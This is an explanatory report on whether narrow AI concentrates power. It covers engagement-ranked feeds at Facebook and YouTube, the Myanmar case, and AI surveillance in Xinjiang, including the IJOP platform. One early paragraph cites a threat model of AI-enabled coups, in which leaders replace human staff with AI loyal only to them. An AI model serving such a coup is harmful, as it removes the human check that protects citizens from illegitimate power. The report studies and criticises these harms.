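# Narrow AI and the concentration of power: surveillance, autonomous weapons and engagement-driven feeds

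## What it means for narrow AI to concentrate power

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is software built or used for one kind of task, such as matching faces, spotting vehicles in drone footage or ordering the posts on a phone screen. Even a general-purpose language model, which can draft an essay or write a computer program, is narrow AI when a police force uses it only to sort camera footage, because the task determines whether the term applies. Governments use narrow AI to watch people, armed forces use it to find and attack targets, and social media companies use it to decide what billions of people see. These uses raise a common worry that they might let a few people do what used to take the cooperation of many.

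Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people can decide for, coerce or steer more people, and fewer can stop them. Concentration comes in degrees, and Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases where one actor or a small group severely disempowers a majority and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the arrangement. A city that lets its police chief search every street camera without a warrant has concentrated power a little, but is nowhere near that extreme.

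Social cohesion is the trust and sense of common membership that let strangers keep agreements, accept a lost election and act together. It matters to the concentration of power because stopping a ruler usually requires the help of strangers.

### Dependence on cooperation

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, since the many always have more force. He concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. People obey because they think the government is useful, has a right to rule, or protects a rightful order of property. Fear is secondary, because one man's bodily force "can reach but a small way", so a tyrant can frighten the public only once other people already obey him. Even a tyrant who drives his subjects like cattle has to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

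Two centuries before Hume, the French judge Étienne de la Boétie, in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, drew the same dependence as a pyramid. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, six thousand more run the provinces and the money, and below those hang perhaps millions with some small stake in the regime. He also claimed that Roman emperors died at the hands of their own archers more often than their guards saved them. (He was writing a polemic, and offered examples, not a count.)

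Rulers need many people to watch, police, fight and persuade for them, and this dependence on cooperation limits their power. Those people can refuse an order, leak it, carry it out badly or change sides. In its published account of how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic argues that illegitimate power grabs have needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to go along, and that this need is "a natural check" that advanced AI could remove. The company therefore wants Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" and refuse to help with such power grabs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which leaders who could replace their personnel with AI systems loyal only to them would no longer need any human supporters for a coup.

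Rulers' dependence on other people has never fully limited their power. La Boétie used his pyramid to argue that tyrannies last because so many of their helpers do well out of them. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it. A ruler may need active help from rather few people, so long as the others do nothing. The dependence also restrains good governments, since officials can obstruct a lawful policy they dislike.

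The literature from Anthropic, Forethought and 80,000 Hours is also mostly about systems far more capable than a face matcher, ones that could do the work of whole ministries and armies. A narrow system replaces people in one kind of job. Everyone else still has to cooperate, from the officer who makes the arrest to the judge who signs the order. So the claim about narrow AI has to be more modest, namely that it reduces the need for cooperation at particular points, by an amount that would have to be measured.

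### Where the limit could loosen

In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed tools that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens, including swarms of fully autonomous weapons, AI-powered mass surveillance and personalised propaganda, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. These are similar to the three uses of narrow AI in this report, though a social media feed can matter even if it carries no one's propaganda.

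Without software, surveillance by a political police force requires people to sit outside flats, open letters and write up what they find. Each of them learns whom the ruler is after, and any of them can warn a neighbour or lose a file. Face-matching software compares every passer-by with a gallery of photographs, and data fusion, which joins separate records about a person into one searchable profile, replaces much of the clerical work. The officers who remain may see only the final list of names.

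An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can deliberately miss or leave, and commanders know this before they give the order. Autonomous weapons require fewer people to carry out an order, though mechanics, armourers and whoever activates the weapon can still refuse. According to The Decoder, Amodei's main concern about these weapons is too few "fingers on the button". An AI targeting system, by contrast, only proposes targets, and a human approves or rejects each one. That person's ability to refuse is meaningful only if he has enough time and information to judge the target.

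Persuasion once needed editors, broadcasters and party workers, any of whom could refuse to spread a message. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items in each user's feed. Whoever controls the ranking needs only a handful of engineers to change what everyone on the platform sees. Users may not notice, since each sees only their own feed. However, showing people something is much easier than convincing them of it. The more common worry is that feeds may set citizens against one another without anyone intending to persuade them, because many platforms rank posts by predicted clicks, comments and viewing time.

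### The watcher example

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a million people and one watcher can follow 60 of them. Without software, the ruler needs about 16,700 watchers to follow everybody (1,000,000 ÷ 60). If software screens everybody and flags 0.5% for a human to follow, the ruler needs about 83 watchers for those 5,000 people (5,000 ÷ 60).

The software reduces the number of watchers needed by a factor that depends only on the share of people it flags. If there are N people, each watcher can follow k of them, and the software flags a share f, the ruler needs N × f ÷ k watchers. Without the software, the ruler needs N ÷ k, so the software cuts the staff by a factor of 1/f, which is 200 here.

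Fewer watchers also means fewer people who might refuse. If one watcher in a hundred would leak, the large force contains about 167 leakers and the small one, on average, fewer than one. The small force still has about a 57% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99⁸³), but a ruler who needs only 83 people can choose them with some care.

The example leaves out the people who install the cameras and keep the system running. With 500 technicians, the staff comes to 583, and the reduction in staff falls from a factor of 200 to about 29. It also leaves out the software's mistakes. If 1,000 of the million are real opponents and the software catches 800 of them, then 4,200 of the 5,000 people under watch are harmless and 200 opponents go unwatched. These errors may not trouble a ruler who only wants people to keep quiet, since knowing about the screening may be enough to silence them. Few rulers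 would have followed everybody by hand anyway. A ruler is more likely to keep his staff and watch more people. With the software, the original 16,700 watchers could cover 200 million. Hiring by Chinese police forces that bought such systems gives some real evidence on this.

### Who holds the power, and over whom

The stakes are clearest in the watcher example, which concerns a state and its citizens, because a state can imprison people and most of them cannot easily leave. Companies cannot arrest their users, and a user can close an account, but companies can decide what a large part of a population reads. They can also use this power against governments. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe the dispute of February 2021 over Australia's proposal to make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news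 outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search service from the country before the parties reached an agreement. The companies' leverage came from the size of their audience at least as much as from any ranking software. The person at the top of a company also depends on others, and Stead and Hobbs count boards and senior executives as the equivalent of a ruler's coalition.

Between states, dependence on cooperation does less work. An attacking government never needed the consent of the country it attacks. It does need its own soldiers to fight and its own public to bear the losses, and machines that fight in the soldiers' place could lower that cost. Stead and Hobbs worry about a military lead large enough to neutralise other countries' deterrents. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen put more weight on the race itself, in which each side cuts corners on safety and neglects other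 dangers. (Their larger claim is that AI can make a catastrophe for all humanity likelier without ever reaching human-level ability.)

These relationships overlap. Private firms build many of the surveillance systems that police forces use. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that surveillance can look legitimate when a private operator runs it, even if it would be unlawful for the state to do the same.

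Cheap AI might also spread power to weaker actors. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but acknowledges that competition between developers could put capable systems in many hands and reduce differences between people. It also expects voters, civil society and the press to fight hard to keep their power if they understand what is happening. Its argument is about advanced AI, but is if anything easier to make for narrow systems. A small armed group can threaten an expensive tank with a cheap drone, and a journalist can run face-matching software on photographs of the police.

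Whether narrow AI concentrates power depends largely on what else each side has. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but a national database of identity photographs, a network of street cameras and the legal power to arrest are very hard to copy. A drone, which works mostly on its own, would therefore probably spread power more readily than a surveillance system, which is of little use without data and police. Power can also spread and concentrate at the same time. A poor state that buys surveillance software gains a little power relative to richer states, but it also gains power over its own citizens.

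### Distrust between citizens

Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side, as distinct from disagreement with its policies. Survey researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer. They ask people to rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral, and subtract the other party's rating from that of the respondent's own party. Someone who rates her own party 80 and the other 30 has a gap of 50 degrees. Someone who rates them 100 and 50 has the same gap but feels no dislike, so it helps to look at the separate ratings too. It is also unclear whether people are rating a party's leaders or its ordinary voters.

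Dislike of this kind could matter to a ruler because joint resistance, like a strike, carries a large risk for each person if few others turn up and a small one if many do. People's willingness to join therefore depends heavily on whether they expect others to, and citizens who distrust half the country will expect less help from it. A ruler can also recruit one side against the other. La Boétie wrote that the despot subdues his subjects "some of them by means of others", as a woodcutter splits a log with a wedge of the same wood, and Hume observed that people in a faction will neglect honour and morality to serve their party. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect this division to feeds. In their account, ranking for engagement amplifies angry material, the public divides, its representatives stop compromising, and trust in democratic institutions declines.

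That argument has many steps, and evidence for one step is only weak evidence for the next. A feed might widen the gap between how warmly people rate their own party and the other one without changing whom they would protest alongside. 80,000 Hours describes three routes to extreme concentration of power, and calls interference with people's ability to understand events and coordinate the least studied of the three. Hostility can also work against a ruler, since people who loathe the governing party are often the quickest to protest. Polarisation seems most likely to weaken resistance that needs both sides, as when a president defies the courts and only his own voters could make him stop.

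### Four tests

Whether a particular system concentrates power is partly an empirical question, and four kinds of evidence help answer it. Each requires a comparison, either with the same place before the system arrived or with a similar place that lacks it. Without one, a report might attribute a police force's obedience and secrecy to software when the force was already obedient and secretive.

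1. Fewer people needed. The evidence is staffing for a given amount of watching, fighting or persuading. A force that keeps its headcount and covers ten times as many people also meets this test.

2. Less ability to refuse. This depends on whether the people who remain know what they are taking part in, have time to judge an order, and can hold up the work by disobeying. A leak counts here as a form of refusal.

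3. Fewer outside checks. Courts, parliaments, journalists and auditors either can find out what the system does and stop it, or they cannot. Anthropic uses similar questions to judge whether a use of power is legitimate, and treats secrecy as often, though not always, a sign of an attempt to escape accountability.

4. Harder reversal. Voters or a new government may or may not be able to switch the system off and undo its effects. Stead and Hobbs list several ways in which they could lose that ability, among them a society's dependence on the system for its ordinary functioning. This test probably matters most, because while reversal stays easy people can still correct a bad result on the other three. A feed's owner can restore an old ranking formula in an afternoon, whereas a government that has used a surveillance system to jail the opposition has removed the people most likely to dismantle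 it.

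## Feeds built to maximise engagement, 2012–2018

In 2012 YouTube began recommending videos by how long people were likely to watch them, and in 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by how much interaction they were likely to start. Both companies wanted people to like the service and keep returning to it. Nobody can measure that in the second it takes to choose the next post, so the companies ranked by engagement, meaning what users do from moment to moment, such as clicking, commenting, sharing or watching to the end.

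Feeds did not always work this way. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a short history in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Until 2016, Twitter mostly showed people what the accounts they followed had posted or retweeted. Around 2010, Facebook ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank, and its engineers decided by hand how much weight a photo should get relative to text. But users soon had more posts than they could read. By 2016, Instagram's users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, so the order of the posts largely determined what they saw.

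### From a thousand posts to one feed

Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, described from inside the company how Facebook selects posts. The software first gathers every post that a user's friends, groups and pages have shared since the last login, along with some older ones the user never saw, usually more than a thousand in total. A simple model cuts these to about 500, which leaves enough computing power to run slower, more powerful models on the posts that remain.

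Those models predict how likely a user is to like, comment on, share or otherwise engage with each post. Narayanan explains that most platforms do this by working out how similar users engaged with similar posts. Two people count as similar mainly because they have engaged with the same things before. The software can predict which users will argue under a post without anyone labelling it as angry or as being about immigration.

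The software then combines the predictions into one number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), over every kind of action

Engineers choose the weights, which set how many likes a comment or a share is worth. The software sorts the posts by score, then makes final adjustments, such as avoiding several videos in a row. The company retrains its models on what the user does next.

Retraining creates a feedback loop because people mostly click what they find near the top, and those clicks then count as evidence of interest. Platforms try to correct for this. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small version of the loop in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). Participants clicked on news stories in a ranked list and could also highlight them. At the model's highest setting, a highlighted click adds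 101 times as much to a story's popularity as an ordinary click, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each get their own list.

People with extreme views highlighted stories more often, so their favourites rose in the ranking and more moderate readers on the same side began to click them too. The two sides' reading became more extreme and further apart than under a shared list ranked by clicks alone. The human experiment changed the bonus and the separate lists together, so its results do not show which mattered more, and it measured what people clicked rather than what they came to believe.

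### A family photo and an angry post

Suppose, for illustration, that a like has a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a share 30, and that either of two posts could go at the top of someone's feed.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photo | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.41 |
| Angry political post | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.80 |

The photo scores 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.41, and the political post scores 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.80. The political post ranks first, although the user is only a quarter as likely to like it, because the weights on rarer actions are so large that small differences in their probability decide the order. The user will most probably ignore both posts. The political post has only a 3% chance of drawing a comment, and the probabilities in this example are high, since Narayanan puts the overall engagement rate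 on most platforms below 1%.

If every action had a weight of 1, the photo would outscore the political post by 0.212 to 0.090. Cutting only the share weight, to 1.5, would still leave the political post ahead by about 0.52 to 0.35. The photo would overtake it only if the comment weight also fell from 15 to below about 7. The photo would also win if the political post came from a stranger and the company multiplied its score by 0.3, reducing it to 0.24, well below the photo's score. Facebook has used both a share weight of 1.5 and a multiplier of 0.3 for strangers.

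### YouTube's move to watch time

Until March 2012 YouTube recommended videos according to how many clicks they received. Creators could attract clicks with misleading titles or suggestive thumbnails, even if viewers left within seconds. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared recommending videos by clicks to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly flipped past it. From the following week the company gave more weight to time watched but still considered clicks to some extent.

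A system that ranks videos by expected watch time multiplies the chance of a click by the number of minutes a viewer who clicks is likely to watch. A video with a lurid thumbnail might have a 10% chance of a click but only one minute of viewing, for a score of 0.1 minutes. A video with a 4% chance of a click and ten minutes of viewing would score 0.4 minutes and rank higher.

In August 2012, YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* reported that people were watching more than 4 billion hours a month on the site, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day. YouTube wanted to become the most important medium in more people's lives. It took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and expected it to bring more revenue for video makers. Its software therefore favoured videos that lengthened the whole visit, including whatever the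 viewer watched afterwards. Viewing time rose immediately. In October, YouTube applied the same principle to search results, according to The Next Web's *YouTube Search now ranks videos according to time spent watching* (2012).

The change was a sensible way to deal with misleading thumbnails. Its weak point was the assumption that longer viewing meant happier viewers, because people also keep watching things that annoy them or that they later wish they had turned off.

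### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook announced its own change on 11 January 2018. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank them higher. Users would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and businesses. Facebook would also keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people.

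Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 also showed a commercial motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Zuckerberg may well have believed in both reasons, since more conversation between friends is also good for the business.

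*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's article for CNN, describes the launch weights given in an internal note of December 2017. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15, though Hagey and Horwitz list some of these replies at 5 and others at 30. A "significant" comment, message or reshare, which usually meant one with at least five different words, was worth 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people involved were connected only by belonging to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

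Facebook used these points to measure the feed's success. Narayanan infers from the leaked documents that Facebook also ranked posts by multiplying the same weights by predicted probabilities, as in the formula above, but Facebook did not publish that formula.

Staff chose the weights in just over a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback was meaningful to give and receive, and ran experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write after getting extra likes or comments. A weight of 30 for a comment therefore partly reflected how well comments kept people posting. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited, since the note mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments.

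By Facebook's own measures, the change worked. The fall in comments slowed and more people used the service each day. The two press accounts differ on whether people spent less time on Facebook as a result. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as the company had predicted, while Metz cites a later internal note according to which time spent on the feed rose.

### What people click and what they say they want

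On Facebook, an angry comment earned a post the same 30 points as a kind one of the same length. Staff noticed in 2019 that people in Myanmar took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, but Metz reports that Facebook still gave every reaction the same weight. Engagement also misses some of what people value. Wang and Zhuo (2015) told Facebook's users in *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos* that people often found a post meaningful without wanting to like, comment on or share it.

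Companies sometimes ask people what they want, but they have far more data on clicks and viewing times. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who in 2016 trained their system on completed views instead of ratings and surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more of them. But he argues that such data mostly record quick, automatic reactions. Someone may swipe past a doctor's reminder about flu jabs, then linger on an angry video and regret it an hour later.

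Facebook surveyed users repeatedly after changing its feed, and Hagey and Horwitz report that in the summer of 2018 many thought their feeds had got worse, even as interactions and daily use improved. One objection to such surveys is that people may report what they think they ought to want, and someone who asks for documentaries but watches quarrels has arguably shown a preference for quarrels. Narayanan finds something like this view common among platform engineers, who assume that if users really want something the data will reveal it. But the people Facebook surveyed were judging feeds they had actually used, so it is harder to dismiss their answers as good intentions.

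Facebook later tried to use such judgements directly. In early 2021 it asked users which posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with more reach were more likely to be rated bad. According to Narayanan, a model successfully demoted these posts, but people then opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version.

### How publishers and parties adapted

People who depend on a feed for an audience soon learn what kind of content it promotes. In 2012 some YouTube creators shortened their videos so that more viewers would finish them, while others padded theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might backfire. After 2018, publishers on Facebook had a reason to provoke arguments.

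In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the new formula. One of BuzzFeed's lists, about things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its pieces on animals and self-care struggled. Hagey and Horwitz point out that BuzzFeed had an interest in blaming the change, which had reduced its traffic. But Facebook's staff investigated and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed received more clicks when they had more negative comments. Metz reports that the staff also examined 13 other publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

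Political parties said much the same. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the new formula. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. The Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and parties have reason to blame somebody else for their attacks. One research firm found a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society, but it counted from the autumn of 2017, just after clashes over Catalan separatism and before Facebook launched its new formula. The change also did not simply reward the angriest publishers. Facebook was showing less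 from publishers of every kind, which in the first half of 2018 cut traffic by 46% at the hard-right site Breitbart and by 12% at ABC News. The new incentive affected which of the remaining posts did best. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, which is true of some countries but does not explain why a party would rewrite its posts in 2018.

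If the parties were right, a few employees of one American company changed the tone of politics in several countries with a set of numbers they had chosen in about a month. This may not count as power, at least if power means securing the outcomes one wants, since nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted nastier elections in Poland. Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over how their ranking affects society.

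Keeping the formula once its effects were known was a more deliberate use of power. Facebook's data scientists had a possible fix, which was to stop boosting posts that the software predicted would be reshared in long chains. The company made this change in the spring of 2020 for posts about health and civic affairs. When staff asked to extend it, Zuckerberg could decide alone for almost three billion users. He was open to a test but, according to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, would not launch the wider change "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction score.

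In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 and that of the angry reaction to zero. Comments kept by far the highest weight, so Narayanan suspects that divisive posts may have done even better afterwards. The worked example gives this some support, since the angry post still scores higher than the family photo after the same cut to the weight of shares.

### Myanmar, 2017

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and village burning against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the country's west. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that there was enough evidence to investigate senior officers for genocide. Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar by then, and the mission wrote that for most of them Facebook was the internet.

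The campaign began months before Facebook changed its ranking formula in January 2018, so the new formula cannot have contributed to it. But when Mosseri announced the change, he made clear that Facebook was already ranking posts partly by reactions, comments and shares. Any case against the ranking in 2017 has to be about this earlier version.

The mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response "slow and ineffective". Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further in March 2018, telling reporters that social media played a "determining role" in the conflict, according to Time. In its written report, the mission described the role of social media as significant and asked for an independent and thorough study of how far posts had led to real violence.

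The report also gives reasons to think the army could have carried out the campaign without the feed. Soldiers did most of the killing, and the mission concluded that the army had orchestrated the attacks across three townships. In some villages, civilians joined in, mostly to loot and burn but also to kill. Officials had spent years calling the Rohingya foreigners and terrorists, on Facebook and elsewhere. If the feed mattered, it was probably by making neighbours more willing to take part and the wider public less inclined to object.

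Facebook commissioned its own review from BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies on human rights. For the resulting *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people and interviewed Facebook employees. They concluded that a minority of users were trying to use the platform to incite violence, in a country with deep-rooted discrimination and weak legal protection. Facebook (2018) said the review had found that the company was not "doing enough" to prevent this before 2018, and agreed. The review was neither an audit nor an investigation of abuses. A critical column on TechYes (2018) quotes BSR's admission that the relationship between posts and offline harm "is not fully understood", and complains that BSR missed a chance to study features such as the share button.

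Neither inquiry could separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from that of the hatred people posted anyway. Doing so would have required comparing what users in Myanmar saw with what an unranked feed would have shown them, since posts by generals and well-known Buddhist nationalists might have reached large audiences either way. Only Facebook had the data for this, and the mission regretted that the company could not provide even country-level figures on hate speech. BSR did not make the comparison, and recommended that Facebook research how hate speech spreads in Myanmar.

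The case against the ranking therefore relies on evidence from elsewhere. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) argued that deleting accounts would achieve little while Facebook's software promoted hateful posts, and cited reports that anger and fear did better on the platform generally. Amnesty International (2022) devoted a chapter to arguing that the platform's mechanics were not neutral. Hate speech does not depend on the 2017 formula. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* still found 612 posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok that international law would allow or require governments to restrict, in a year of monitoring that ended in July 2026.

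Facebook could have run the comparison itself, and it eventually planned a similar one. In an undated note, staff proposed to stop using predicted reshares to rank any post in countries they considered at risk, and to measure the effect on misinformation and inflammatory content. They described the effect on misinformation as proven. A colleague replied that the linked data on reshares covered only the United States, and asked whether there was any from the at-risk countries.

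## AI surveillance in China and its export, 2014–2023

During this period, police forces across China were buying facial recognition software. The Communist Party had monitored people since 1949 through their workplaces, residence permits and secret personal files. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains that these methods worked less well after 1979, when people began to move around the country and take private jobs. With cameras and databases, the police could track people as they moved around.

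*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes an August 2018 contract in which a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a face-recognition system to cover at least 30 million people.

### From a face to an alert

Face-recognition software first finds the faces in an image, then straightens and crops each one. A neural network, a program trained on many photographs, turns each crop into a vector, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. During training, engineers adjust the network until photographs of the same person give similar vectors and those of different people give dissimilar ones. The individual numbers need not correspond to any feature a person would name, such as the width of a nose.

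To compare two faces, the software measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction. For vectors a and b, each of length 1, the calculation is:

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂

Identical vectors score 1, and unrelated faces usually score near 0. An operator sets a threshold, say 0.6, and the software raises an alert when a passer-by's match with someone on a watchlist scores above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people the police want, because bad light, a mask or an old photograph can lower the score of a true match.

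Software that unlocks a phone makes a single comparison, while software behind a street camera compares each passer-by with everyone on a list, and each comparison can produce a false match. If the list has 10,000 people and the police want false alerts for only 0.1% of passers-by, the software must make a false match in only about one comparison in ten million.

### Nine right and a hundred wrong

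Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, 10 of whom are on the watchlist. The software flags 90% of the listed people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The police get 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones (0.001 × 99,990). Because so few of the people scanned are on the watchlist, about 92% of the alerts are wrong even though the software classifies about 99.9% of people correctly.

If a stricter threshold cut detection to 70% and the false alert rate to 0.01%, the police would get 7 true alerts and 10 false ones, but would miss 3 of the 10 people on the list.

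Whether the police will accept the original setting depends on who bears the consequences of its mistakes. If catching a listed person is worth v to the police and stopping an innocent one does them harm c, following up every alert is worthwhile when 9v is greater than 100c, or when v is more than about 11 times c. The harm to the police is large if people can sue, complain to a newspaper or vote out the mayor. Otherwise, it is only a few minutes of an officer's time. As in the watcher example, a government that mainly wants people to keep quiet may not mind the errors.

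The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) drew on a leaked police database from Ürümqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region in north-west China. One report in the database covers a week of April 2018 in a neighbourhood of about 30,000 people. Officers searched 2,057 phones and checked 935 faces, and recorded "No suspects." This is unsurprising if wanted people are rare. At the example's rate of 1 in 10,000, 935 checks would include a listed person in only about one week out of eleven.

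The searches caused some difficulties for the police. Their own reports from 2017 include complaints from residents whom officers had checked three times in one night, and some people went back to older phones to avoid the trouble. The police treated this as a problem of public opinion, and nobody in the neighbourhood could take them to an independent court.

### Joining the records

Face recognition can identify people who pass a camera, but police in Xinjiang got most of the information they wanted from data fusion, in which software matches records from different sets. The records must share some item, which in Xinjiang was usually a person's national identity card number.

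Human Rights Watch gives the example of petrol stations in Xinjiang, where since July 2016 drivers have had to swipe their identity cards before filling up, while a camera reads the number plate. The station's records show who filled up which car, and the vehicle register shows who owns it. Either set of records would be fairly harmless alone, but software can combine them to list everyone who bought petrol for a car registered to somebody else. Most of these people have probably just borrowed the car.

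Data fusion also means that fewer people can refuse to help the police. Officers no longer have to ask a petrol station attendant or a clerk at the vehicle registry for information, either of whom might have warned the driver.

### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Most of China's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, live in Xinjiang. The government began interning them and other Turkic Muslims on a large scale in 2017, and Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates of up to a million people in the camps. The police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to decide whom to investigate.

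In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to communicate with IJOP, and enlisted Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. They were able to work out what the app prompted officials to record and investigate. But because they had no password and did not connect to the police servers, they learned little about how the central system worked.

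IJOP collected information from street cameras, some with face recognition, and from devices that log the identifying codes of nearby phones. It also appears to have drawn on records of electricity use, petrol purchases and parcel deliveries. Officials gathered much of the rest in person. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit homes regularly. During these visits, the app prompted them to enter details as small as a person's blood type and exact height.

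Much of what drew attention was ordinary and legal. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. People could also be investigated for using more electricity than normal, staying abroad "too long", letting a phone drop off the network or having a relative who had just got a new phone number. Most of these rules had nothing to do with religion, although officials also watched for peaceful religious acts such as preaching without permission. But the police did not treat everyone alike. The Intercept found that the Ürümqi database had a marker that grouped Uyghurs with terrorists and former convicts, and no equivalent for the Han Chinese majority.

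A flag sent an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. If the flag was for unusual electricity use, the officer had to find out the reason, select it from a menu that included new appliances, renovation and "no explanation", and decide whether the police should look further. When someone on a list passed through a checkpoint, the app's code allowed for three responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

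Leaked government bulletins, published in 2019 by ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, suggest that officers seldom used their chance to weed out false alerts at this stage. In one week of June 2017, IJOP produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested another 706, together about two-thirds of the list. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that they put 2,096 more under preventive surveillance. Officials failed to detain some of the others because they could not find them, or because the people listed had died and someone else was using their identity cards. The leaked instructions required officials to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion.

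Police could keep watching people even after clearing them. The Intercept describes a Uyghur man whom officers in Ürümqi picked up in 2018 after an IJOP order to investigate a WeChat group offering free travel. He had never heard of the group, and the officers wrote that they did not suspect him. They still confiscated his phone and arranged for an official to visit his household regularly, apparently because of his sister's religious activities.

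Human Rights Watch found that much of IJOP seemed to consist of simple "if a, then b" rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. The central system may have used more advanced methods that the app did not reveal, but none of the rules that Human Rights Watch recovered needed them. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined the bulletins for ICIJ, by contrast called IJOP a system that substitutes AI for human judgement. Borrowing a car or using a foreign app could lead to detention in a camp because officials were ordered to detain anyone they could not clear.

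IJOP also did little to reduce the government's need for staff. It created so much work that one official described colleagues' eyes as "tired and reddened". The region filled with checkpoints and small street-corner police stations, 40 of them in the Ürümqi neighbourhood where officers found no suspects. This is closer to the version of the watcher example in which the ruler keeps all his staff and watches far more people.

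The larger effect was probably on those officials' ability to refuse. The app logged where they were when they submitted a report, scored how well they completed their tasks, and let superiors check on them. During the campaign, the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal, and those from ethnic minorities were in particular danger. An official in an older police state could have pretended to visit a family and made up a conversation for his report. Under IJOP this was riskier because his phone might show that he had never gone.

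Centralised records are also easier to leak. The leaked Ürümqi database holds 52 gigabytes of data in close to 250 million rows, which would have been impractical to smuggle out on paper. Outsiders know as much as they do about Xinjiang partly because the police recorded so much of their work digitally.

### The Chinese government's account

The Chinese government says its measures in Xinjiang stopped terrorism. Before those measures, Uyghur rioters killed nearly 200 people in Ürümqi in 2009, most of them Han Chinese, and attackers killed dozens of civilians in several cities from 2013. The government claimed in a March 2019 white paper that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014.

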